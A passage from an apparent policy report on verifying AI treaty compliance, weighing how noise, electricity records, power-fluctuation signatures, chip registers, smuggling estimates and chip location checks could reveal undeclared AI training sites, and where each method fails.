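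Hospitals, airports and telephone exchanges also test backup generators, so exhaust from a test does not by itself identify a data centre. Even if an observer could tie the exhaust to a data centre, it would not show whether the chips were running, because operators test generators even when the chips are idle.

### Hum, fan noise and vibration

Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, which is 100 or 120 hertz depending on the country. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered whether this hum could expose data centres on the seabed. They judged such data centres an unlikely way to evade a treaty, and easiest to notice during construction and maintenance. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce sound in the same narrow band, so to identify a data centre, listeners would also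 need to study the weaker overtones, confirm that the source was stationary, and check that nobody had declared an installation there.

On land, sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. For N identical machines close together, the level at a distance of r metres is roughly:

level = level of one machine at 1 metre + 10 log₁₀ N − 20 log₁₀ r

Teague and colleagues cite an industry standard of 60 to 61 decibels for transformers with a capacity of about 1 to 2 megavolt-amperes. Twenty of them, enough for about 40 MW, would produce about 34 decibels at 100 metres and 14 at 1 km. The hum would be faint at the fence, and ordinary background noise would mask it well before 1 km.

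In quiet countryside, people might hear a site's cooling fans from several kilometres away. If each of 40 chillers produced 90 decibels at 1 metre, the combined level would be about 46 decibels at 1 km and 32 at 5 km. The 90-decibel figure is illustrative, not a measurement at a data centre, and the calculation ignores wind, walls and absorption by the air. Factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines make similar noise, but a complaint from neighbours could still be a useful tip because it comes with a location.

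Koopmanschap and Barten suggest detecting vibrations from fans and compressors, which could be especially useful for underground sites that satellites cannot see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction. Excavation may be easier to detect than a data centre operating inside an existing mine, but it would not show what the builders planned to install. Again, no published trial seems to give a detection range or a false-alarm rate for noise and vibration from data centres on land.

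## Can electricity use reveal a site, and show that it trains AI models?

A data centre that buys power from the public grid gives off no turbine exhaust, but its utility keeps records of planning for the load, building equipment to carry it and metering it for billing. Investigators could search these records for an undeclared site. A meter that takes readings more often than a billing meter could also show how the site's demand changes from second to second. This could help identify training, because its power demand rises and falls in a regular pattern that most other loads lack.

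### What a utility knows about its customers

A large site appears in a utility's files long before the first chip arrives, because the developer has to request a connection, the utility has to study whether its lines can carry the load, and someone has to build a substation. Utilities now ask data centres for much more than the number of megawatts they need. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reports that on 22 July 2026 a single fault on a power line in Virginia caused about 3,800 MW of data-centre load to switch to backup power, which threatened the balance between supply and demand. Grid operators therefore want computer models that predict how each site will respond to a fault. Southern Company, a US utility, asks for models of the site as planned, as built and as finally adjusted, and checks them again after any major change.

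A developer who wanted tens of megawatts from such a utility would have to describe the site as a computing load or invent a detailed cover story. A fault on the grid could expose a false story. When the voltage dips, many data centres switch their computers to batteries and then to generators, and a site running on generators usually cannot return to the grid for 20 to 30 minutes. A supposed factory that behaved this way would deserve a closer look. This behaviour is only a clue, because some data centres stay connected through a fault. Cheerla also warns that data from recorders at the grid connection cannot always show whether a site switched to backup power or cut its computing workload.

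The metered load itself is another clue. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest looking for customers whose demand is high and nearly flat, day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less power when people go home. How useful this is depends on how many other customers have a similar load:

| Continuous load | Approximate capacity | Data centres of at least this size worldwide | Other customers with similar loads |
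|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1 MW | 1,000 H100-equivalents | No separate estimate | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, supermarkets, telephone exchanges |
| 0.1 MW | 100 H100-equivalents | 10,000 to 30,000 | Mid-size businesses, of which the United States has millions |

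The 10 MW estimate is probably too low, since it misses some company-owned and Chinese data centres. Even so, a utility has few customers of that size and could check each one by hand. Some would be cryptocurrency mines. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

At 100 kW, there would be too many businesses to check by hand, and an automatic rule that wrongly flagged 1% of a million businesses would produce 10,000 false alarms.

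### Power made on site

A site that generates all its own electricity does not appear in the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this a fairly simple way for a site of any size to defeat power monitoring. They add that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power may make self-generation look normal.

The fuel still has to come from somewhere. Suppose the 40 MW example site ran on diesel engines that turned 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. It would burn fuel at a rate of 100 MW, and a litre of diesel holds about 36 million joules:

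100,000,000 ÷ 36,000,000 ≈ 2.8 litres a second, or 240,000 litres a day

That is eight large tankers every day, or 800 over a 100-day run. At the same efficiency, natural gas generation would need about 230,000 cubic metres a day, which in practice would have to come by pipeline. The pipeline company meters what it delivers, so investigators would need its records instead of the electricity company's. The gas turbines' air permits and exhaust would still be possible clues.

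Solar power avoids fuel deliveries but needs a lot of land. If panels produced a fifth of their rated output on average, a steady 40 MW would require 200 MW of panels, plus large batteries. At two hectares per megawatt, the panels would cover 4 square kilometres.

A site beside an existing power station is harder to spot. It could take electricity directly from the station instead of the public grid, and the station's fuel deliveries and exhaust might not change. Investigators would have to notice that the station was selling less electricity than its fuel use implied.

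### Cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines

Apparently no one has published a search for hidden AI sites using electricity records. The closest real tests are searches for cannabis farms and illegal cryptocurrency mines. Cannabis growers run powerful lamps indoors for many hours a day. A 2006 law in British Columbia, Canada, let municipalities ask the electricity company for the addresses of homes using more than 93 kWh a day, about three times the average. That averages 3.9 kW, roughly what three H100s need with cooling. A threshold this low could in principle flag even the smallest training run in the treaty proposals if someone ran it at home, but it would also flag homes with electric heating or a hot tub.

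Many growers and miners avoid both the bill and the record by connecting their equipment ahead of the meter. The theft creates a different trace, because the utility can compare what it sends to a neighbourhood with what its customers' meters record:

unexplained power = power sent to the neighbourhood − total on customers' meters − normal losses

Malaysia's national utility has installed meters at local substations to look for such gaps. The energy ministry reported that illegal miners stole electricity worth 4.6 billion ringgit (about $1.1 billion) at 13,827 premises between 2020 and August 2025. That averages about $80,000 per site, which at an assumed price of 10 cents per kWh would pay for a load of about 90 kW running for a year. The utility therefore found thousands of sites in the size class that is hardest to spot in ordinary records. But the theft made these sites easier to find,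 and an AI developer who paid the bill would leave no gap.

In spring 2025, Kuwait's electricity ministry targeted cryptocurrency mining in about 100 homes in the Al-Wafrah area, some of which were using up to 20 times the normal amount of power. The ministry said that the area's consumption fell by 55% within about a week. This is strong evidence that it had found a large share of the local mining, but such extreme use is unusually easy to notice in a residential area, and the same load in an industrial area might attract no attention.

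Investigators can find a site that uses a lot of electricity and still be wrong about what the electricity is for. In May 2021 West Midlands Police raided an industrial unit in Sandwell, near Birmingham, expecting a cannabis farm. They had reports of people visiting at all hours, they could see ventilation ducts and wiring, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. Inside they found about 100 computers mining bitcoin on stolen electricity.

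Counts of raided sites do not show how much cryptocurrency mining the authorities missed, but Iran and China provide some evidence. Iran began licensing mining in 2019, and its state electricity company offered rewards for reporting unlicensed mines. But in May 2021 President Hassan Rouhani said that 85% of the country's mining was unlicensed.

China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, and the region of Inner Mongolia opened a telephone line for reporting suspected mines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracks miners' locations through the internet addresses they use to join mining pools. In its data, China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell to zero in July and August 2021, jumped to about 22% in September, and was still 21% in January 2022. The Centre thought it unlikely that miners had rebuilt so much capacity in a month, and more likely that many had kept working and hidden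 their addresses. It also reported that underground miners relied on off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites.

If bitcoin mining used about 100 TWh a year at the time, a fifth of it would be more than 2 GW. Even allowing for the uncertainty in internet addresses, this is a strong reason to doubt that a limit could be enforced through power use alone. However, it does not show that a single 40 MW site could have stayed hidden. Mining machines work independently and need only a slow internet connection, so an owner can spread them over hundreds of buildings. Most large training runs need very fast links between the chips, which favours a single site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that this difference will shrink as developers learn to train across many data centres.

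### Why thousands of chips change power together

Once electricity records have led investigators to a large computing site, fluctuations in its power demand might show whether it trains models. In large-scale training, each chip works on its own share of the data, then exchanges results with the others before the next step begins. The chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and much less while they wait. Because every chip has to wait for the slowest, the power use of thousands of chips rises and falls together.

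An H100's power can fall by 80% within milliseconds during these exchanges, according to *EasyRider* (2026). *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) estimates the effect on the grid. It assumes that an H100 moves between 700 watts at full load and 100 watts when idle, and that its power supply is 90% efficient:

swing per chip = (700 − 100) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 667 watts

For 100,000 chips, demand would rise and fall by 66.7 MW. The 29,000 chips in the example run would produce a swing of about 19 MW, nearly half the site's total load. Actual swings may be smaller. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) assumes a drop of only about 30% during the exchange, which would reduce the example's swing to about 7 MW.

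If the chips changed power at unrelated times, their fluctuations would mostly cancel, and the total fluctuation would grow only with the square root of the number of chips. For 29,000 chips, the square root is about 170, so with the same 667-watt swing per chip, demand would typically vary by only about 0.1 MW. This is why inference, in which a finished model answers users' questions, should look smoother from outside. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes that operators may divide inference among smaller groups of synchronised servers. Mining machines do not need to wait for each other.

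Measured swings in power use during training repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters*. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data centre with 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. When most of the chips work on one training job, the swings can threaten grid stability and may damage the site's own electrical equipment.

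### What grid operators have recorded

The best evidence that this rhythm can be detected outside the site comes from Dominion, the utility that serves Virginia's large concentration of data centres. Dominion analysed about a year of data from fast sensors on its grid and found demand rising and falling at about 0.40 hertz, or once every 2.5 seconds. According to Cheerla, engineers first mistook the pattern for grid instability, but the measurements showed that it came from the computing workload. The timing fits training, but Cheerla does not report that anyone confirmed what the computers were doing.

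*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* notes that other grid monitoring reports have linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 hertz. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert about large loads. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), the alert named AI training among the loads most likely to cause such oscillations. It also named electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap steel, so a strong oscillation could come from a steelworks instead.

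A data centre can also produce oscillations unrelated to training. Dominion recorded an oscillation of almost 15 hertz that lasted about two hours in an area with many data centres. The owner of one facility confirmed that its backup power equipment had caused it.

In all these cases, engineers were trying to explain a disturbance in areas they knew had data centres. None of the reports gives the share of training runs that grid sensors detect, or the number of false alarms the sensors would produce in a search for an unknown site.

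### From the chip to the substation

Researchers have tested four ways of recognising training, each with sensors in a different place. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings from inside the chip, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) uses a current probe clamped around one chip's supply cable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a single meter for a whole facility. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) simulates measurements at three substations on a shared grid.

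| Study | Where the sensor sits | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Inside the chip | 1,404 real runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip | 98.2% of readings correctly classified as training or not |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | On one chip's supply cable | 930 real recordings from one H200 | 97% correctly classified as training, inference or non-AI work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At the facility's meter | Simulation | At least 96% of training detected, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods |
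| Chaudhary and colleagues | At three substations | Simulation | 52% of synchronised periods detected, with false alarms in 20.8% of the others |

Both studies with real measurements needed access to the chips. Rahman and Tajdari included 36 runs of cryptocurrency mining in their workloads, so their result is also evidence that software can tell training from mining. But the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so the method works against a dishonest operator only if the chips are protected against false readings. On the hardest workloads, including some that the researchers had disguised, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

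Gargiulo and Kulp's probe belongs to the inspector, which makes false readings much harder to produce. It took 10 million measurements a second in five-second recordings. The main sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model, which occurs because this step spends more time moving data than calculating.

The 97% result does not apply to a meter outside the building. The probe registers only changes faster than 34 times a second, and most of the useful information was in changes slower than about 20,000 times a second. Cheerla notes that power supplies smooth out very fast changes, so a whole facility's demand takes at least about 50 milliseconds to rise or fall. Detection with an outside meter would therefore lose nearly all of the detail used in the probe result and have to rely on the much slower rhythm of the training steps.

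That rhythm is harder to follow than it sounds, because a slow chip or a busy network link can change the length of each step. Kimpson and colleagues therefore divided each five-minute trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measured how strongly the power fluctuated at each frequency. Their program then looked for a strong signal whose frequency changed only gradually from frame to frame. Its score is:

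V = (1/N) × max [ΣLⱼ − Σ|kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|]

Here N is the number of frames and kⱼ is the frequency step chosen in frame j. Lⱼ measures how far the signal at that frequency rises above that frame's typical level. The second sum penalises jumps in frequency, so random peaks at unrelated frequencies score poorly. When the frequency of the simulated training wandered by 0.4 hertz, this method detected every run, while a simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 23%.

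The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%. Ordinary billing meters record consumption every 15 to 60 minutes. Their records might help locate a site, but they are far too infrequent to show how power use rises and falls during training. Grid operators already use sensors that take 30 or 60 readings a second, which is more than enough if one is close to the site.

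A test with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods would flag a lawful site nearly three times a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore add up the evidence over many periods before raising an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days of lawful activity, the combined test raised three false alarms. It was also fairly robust to deliberate concealment. Even with the most effective disguise they tried, the test detected training within a day in 87% of simulated runs. In a small training experiment, that disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

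These figures are promising, but they depend on how well the simulation matches a real facility. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements but had to construct the inference part themselves. Real inference may be more regular than they assumed. They point out that processing a large batch of stored questions could produce a cycle like training's. On a real A100, an older NVIDIA chip, they also found an oscillation between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz caused by the chip's own power management. That range includes Dominion's 0.40 hertz, although such oscillations should mostly cancel across thousands of independently controlled chips.

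The substation study is closer to a search from outside, and its results are much weaker. It assumes that three data centres share one training job, so their power demand should change together. Chaudhary and colleagues measure this with an index. If every pair of sites has the same correlation ρ, the index for N sites is:

index = [1 + (N − 1)ρ] ÷ N

For three sites, the index ranges from 0.33, when they vary independently, to 1, when they are perfectly synchronised. In the simulation, it was already about 0.52 during normal operation because the sites' cooling systems ran on a common cycle. This made training hard to distinguish, and the method caught only five of the 13 synchronised episodes. Based on its published rates, it correctly flagged about 53 of the 102 time windows with synchronised activity and wrongly flagged about 139 of the other 668. Only about 28% of its alarms were therefore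 correct, even though the researchers knew where all three data centres were.

No published result shows that a sensor outside a site's fence can reliably distinguish a real training run from other computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* said in 2024 that recognising workloads from power use would probably be difficult if a determined state tried to hide them. The 2026 tests are somewhat encouraging for known sites where inspectors can install their own meter, but they don't make it possible to search a whole country for training runs by their power use.

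### Smoothing and reinforcement learning

Grid operators want data centres to remove the power fluctuations that would help an inspector. Cheerla reports that Southern Company limits a site's fluctuations to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, and to 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 hertz. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* calculates that fluctuations at a training run's main frequency have an amplitude of about 249 watts per H100. If the 10 MW limit applies to amplitude, a run on more than about 40,000 H100s would need smoothing. The 29,000-chip example would reach about 7 MW and could comply without smoothing.

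Training may still be detectable under such a limit. A fluctuation of several megawatts could be easy to measure at the site's own connection, where the utility needs a fast recorder to check compliance. But a site can smooth its power draw much more than the rule requires, which makes detection harder.

Meta's engineers wrote software that gives the chips meaningless calculations to do whenever the real work pauses. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power demand and slowed the work by less than 3%. Equipment in the computer cabinets can also smooth demand. The design in *EasyRider* lets a cabinet's power use fall by 80% almost at once while its draw from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds.

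An operator can therefore have a lawful reason to install equipment that hides training from a facility meter, so its presence would not be evidence of concealment. If a large battery smooths the power draw, Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a second meter between the battery and the chips, or measuring the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the equipment is inside the cabinets, the meter has to be placed closer to the chips. Meta's method is harder to counter because the chips themselves keep drawing power during the pauses.

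Changes in how developers train models can also make training harder to detect. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Making the attempts is the same kind of computation as answering users' questions, which is called inference. Suppose one round takes five minutes, four of them spent on attempts. The power demand would look like inference 80% of the time, and the full cycle would repeat only once every 300 seconds. Kimpson and colleagues searched for rhythms that repeat at least once every 3.3 seconds, so their search would miss this cycle.

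Moving the sensor to the chip would not necessarily solve this. Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made contained at least one complete update of the model, the step that made training easiest to recognise. A five-second recording taken at random during a five-minute round of reinforcement learning might contain no update. An inspector would have to record for minutes at a time and choose the right chips, since a developer can use one group of chips to generate the model's attempts at a task and another to update the model.

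## Can counting chips and equipment show that some are missing?

Sensors can detect an undeclared training run only if someone points them at the right place. Investigators can also count chips, starting from the factories. If they know how many AI chips exist and can locate most of them, they can estimate from the remainder how much computing could be hidden, but not where. Nuclear inspectors call this kind of comparison a material balance.

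### How a material balance works

Inspectors use it to check that no plutonium or enriched uranium has left a declared plant. They compare the operator's records with what they measure at the end of a period:

unaccounted for = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

The gap between the recorded and measured amounts is rarely zero, even when nothing has been stolen, because some material sticks to pipes and every measurement has an error. If the error is a fixed percentage, it grows with the amount handled. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. A thief could take enough for one bomb and leave a gap no larger than ordinary errors produce.

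For the world's AI chips, the equation is simpler:

unaccounted for = chips produced − chips scrapped − chips located

Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects with serial numbers. A register of every chip could have missing or false entries but no measurement error, and inspectors could check it by sampling. Suppose it lists 20 million chips, and 29,000 of them, enough for the earlier example run, have secretly been moved elsewhere. The formula for random air samples in the search for krypton-85 also applies here, with the share of chips missing replacing the plume's share of the region. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing, inspectors would have to try to locate about 2,100 chips chosen at random from the register, or about one in 10,000.

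Ordinary mistakes would complicate the result. If they made one entry in 1,000 wrong, the sample would contain on average two innocent gaps and three real ones, and inspectors would have to investigate them all.

A worldwide register of this kind has only been proposed, but so few companies make advanced chips and the equipment to produce them that one would be practical. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

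Inspectors could also check the number of chips independently by counting memory. An H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If a chipmaker declared a million H100s but had received 5.2 million stacks, the extra 200,000 would be enough for 40,000 undeclared chips. Some of the extra stacks would be spares or rejects, so inspectors would have to count those too.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Each country would compare these records with the clusters its companies had declared, and foreign inspectors would check samples. Scher and colleagues expect that even secret government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

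### The unexplained million

The nearest thing to a world balance comes from Epoch AI's estimates of sales and ownership, which Koopmanschap and Barten used in 2026. The figures run to the end of 2025:

| | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 million | 17% |

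Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace much of the last two groups, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This figure is their judgement rather than a count, and they treat it as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

A million H100-equivalents is about 34 times what the example run needs. In 100 days, they could together perform about 3.4×10^27 FLOP, more than any limit in the treaty proposals. A single site that size would need about 1,400 MW at the H100's efficiency and would be hard to hide. A site with 29,000 chips would be much easier to hide and would use only 0.14% of all chips produced. Detecting a gap that small at two standard deviations would require the error in the whole balance to be below 0.07%.

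The published estimates are much less precise than that, because nobody has counted the chips. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's revenue and divides it among customers using Nvidia's statements, analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. About a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity belongs to owners for whom no full breakdown exists. The estimates still show fairly well who owns most of the chips. According to Epoch AI, the five largest cloud and internet companies held 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025.

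Small assumptions matter a great deal at the scale of one training run. The largest customers pay less per chip, so the same revenue represents more chips. If they have a share h of the market and get a discount d, their number of chips has to be multiplied by:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If the discount applies to half the market, the factor is 1.026 for a 5% discount and 1.056 for a 10% discount. The difference is about 30,000 chips per million, which is enough for the example run.

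Even an unusually open company's chips are hard to count precisely. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, publishes its power capacity every quarter and has disclosed its number of chips for some years. Epoch AI estimates that its working fleet at the end of 2025 was 781,000 H100-equivalents, while a cross-check based on power gives 734,000. The estimates differ by only about 6%, but that difference of 47,000 H100-equivalents is larger than the example cluster.

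Chips can seem to be missing because of counting errors or delivery delays, even when no one is hiding them. On 15 April, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a double count of some of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. The error was as large as the quantity Koopmanschap and Barten call unaccounted for. Epoch AI also estimates that only about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming a delivery delay of three months. Inspectors who counted only working chips would therefore have found about 4 million missing.

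Chips can also wait in warehouses for political reasons. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. That is 20 times as many chips as in the example cluster.

The total has grown quickly since then. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of all shipments, which implies 4.5 million for all makers. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If that trend held, makers sold about 22 million in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all previous years combined, and the total reached about 42 million. Figures in Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI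 data centers*, imply about 44 million as early as July, some 8 million above the trend, although they may include sites still under construction. An error of 5% on 42 million is 2.1 million, so the unexplained amount could double even if no more chips were hidden.

### Where the balance fails

A count that begins today misses chips companies bought earlier. For example, China probably bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s legally between 2020 and the first US export controls in October 2022, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Owners may since have resold, broken or discarded some of them. If owners discarded 3% of 20 million chips without recording it, 600,000 would appear to be missing.

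Chips are also harder to count when a country makes its own. Huawei is China's largest maker, but at least ten other Chinese companies design AI chips. Many of ChinaTalk's figures come from share prospectuses and company reports, which a government planning a secret programme could stop companies from publishing. Watching TSMC and the three memory makers would not make up for the missing figures if China could produce every part itself.

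ChinaTalk estimates China's computing capacity from all sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

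A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing China's AI models need, also came to about 2.8 million. This makes the total more credible, but ChinaTalk is confident in its estimate only to within a factor of ten.

Rented chips are the largest and least certain item, and a material balance cannot reveal them because they stay in the building where the register lists them, under the owner's name, while someone in another country uses them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use chips abroad for large training runs, citing communication delays. This is weak reassurance, since a customer who rented a whole site would have fast links between its chips.

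For the same reason, the unexplained million is not an upper limit on undeclared computing. An undeclared run could take place inside a known data centre, where every chip would still be accounted for.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Smuggling is a test of how well governments can track chips, because US export controls already require sellers to keep the best ones out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and 23 times the size of the example cluster. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies, so they could account for a large part of the unexplained million.

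Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it added up public allegations that chips had left lawful supply chains, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false claims and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, so each chip in a known case counts as four. Each would count as ten if the detection rate were 10%, and as 1.25 if it were 80%. The assumption is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody knows the rate for chip smuggling. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

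The second estimate starts from the black market inside China:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share sold through such sellers

Epoch AI assumed that 38 to 150 sellers each moved 204 to 12,000 chips in 2024, and that these sellers handled 82% of smuggled chips. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, which gives about 143,000 smuggled chips that year after adding the other 18%. The full simulation gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents over both years.

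The combined range is narrower than either original range, partly because Epoch AI averaged the simulated results. This makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because the two original estimates share some of the same cases, and the number of sellers and their sales are little more than informed guesses.

Rival estimates are somewhat lower:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total | 90% range |
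|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | 103,000 | Not estimated | Not estimated | 13,000 to 599,000 for 2024 |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

CNAS, a US think tank, estimated about 140,000 physical chips for 2024, which Epoch AI converts to 103,000 H100-equivalents because many were older models. ChinaTalk counted them as 140,000. The three estimates agree partly because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for the black market. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

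### How the schemes came to light

US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed it on to China. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million arrived in China in April and May 2025, and the front company could not have stored or used the quantities it was buying. Epoch AI reports that the US Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the company long before the indictment became public. Comparing purchases with the buyer's capacity can expose a front company, but in this case billions of dollars of servers had already left the factory. Server makers' sales records are also a weak basis for such checks, since the accused worked for the server maker.

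The clearest use of a material balance concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips unaccounted for

Epoch AI puts the missing chips at about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The comparison worked because it covered one company and checked import records against an inventory, but it did not show where the chips had gone. Some could have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the US Justice Department has taken over the investigation.

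Smaller cases include the Hao Global case, where a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, and another concerning 400 A100s. Epoch AI's list records the quantities but, for most cases, not what first alerted the authorities. Journalists found several other schemes by talking to the sellers, who have to advertise to find customers and break no Chinese law by selling the chips. A broker who called himself William described an order worth $120 million, so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. A secret government project would not need to advertise, so this source of evidence would largely disappear.

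Comparing two countries' records of the same trade can reveal discrepancies across many companies at once. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices and mix of chips in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap does not prove smuggling, because countries often record the same trade differently, especially when goods pass through a third country. But it identifies a route to investigate, and smugglers would have to falsify the records in both countries to remove it.

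*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combined Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government records and company registers. Together, these pointed to purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the owners behind an importer of $4.6 billion of chips. An investigator can trace the names in these records to an address, whereas a worldwide gap of a million chips doesn't show whom or where to investigate.

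A black market of this size does not mean that large secret clusters exist. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. A buyer who needed 29,000 would have to place about 100 to 145 such orders without anyone noticing the pattern. ChinaTalk says Nvidia would not repair the chips in such a cluster, although other engineers might be able to.

### Asking a chip where it is

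Location checks could show that a chip had moved without anyone visiting the building. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

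A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km of it. If smugglers had taken the chip to Beijing, more than 4,000 km away, its reply would take at least 40 milliseconds. They could delay the reply but could not make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. However, someone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from Kuala Lumpur while the chip was in Beijing.

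The simplest evasion is to disconnect the chip. A missing report is therefore suspicious, but chips also stop reporting for innocent reasons, such as when they break, lose power or sit in storage. If 10 million chips had to report each week and 1% failed to, 100,000 chips would be unaccounted for, over three times as many as the example run needs. A whole server room that stopped reporting at once would be easier to notice than the same number of chips spread over many owners. Even a correct report would show only where the chip was, not who was renting it or whether it was training a model.

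Scher and colleagues note that existing chips would need new firmware (the software built into the hardware), which owners could refuse to install. They suggest bundling it with security updates. They expect the approach to work better against individuals than against governments, which could probably defeat the security of today's chips.

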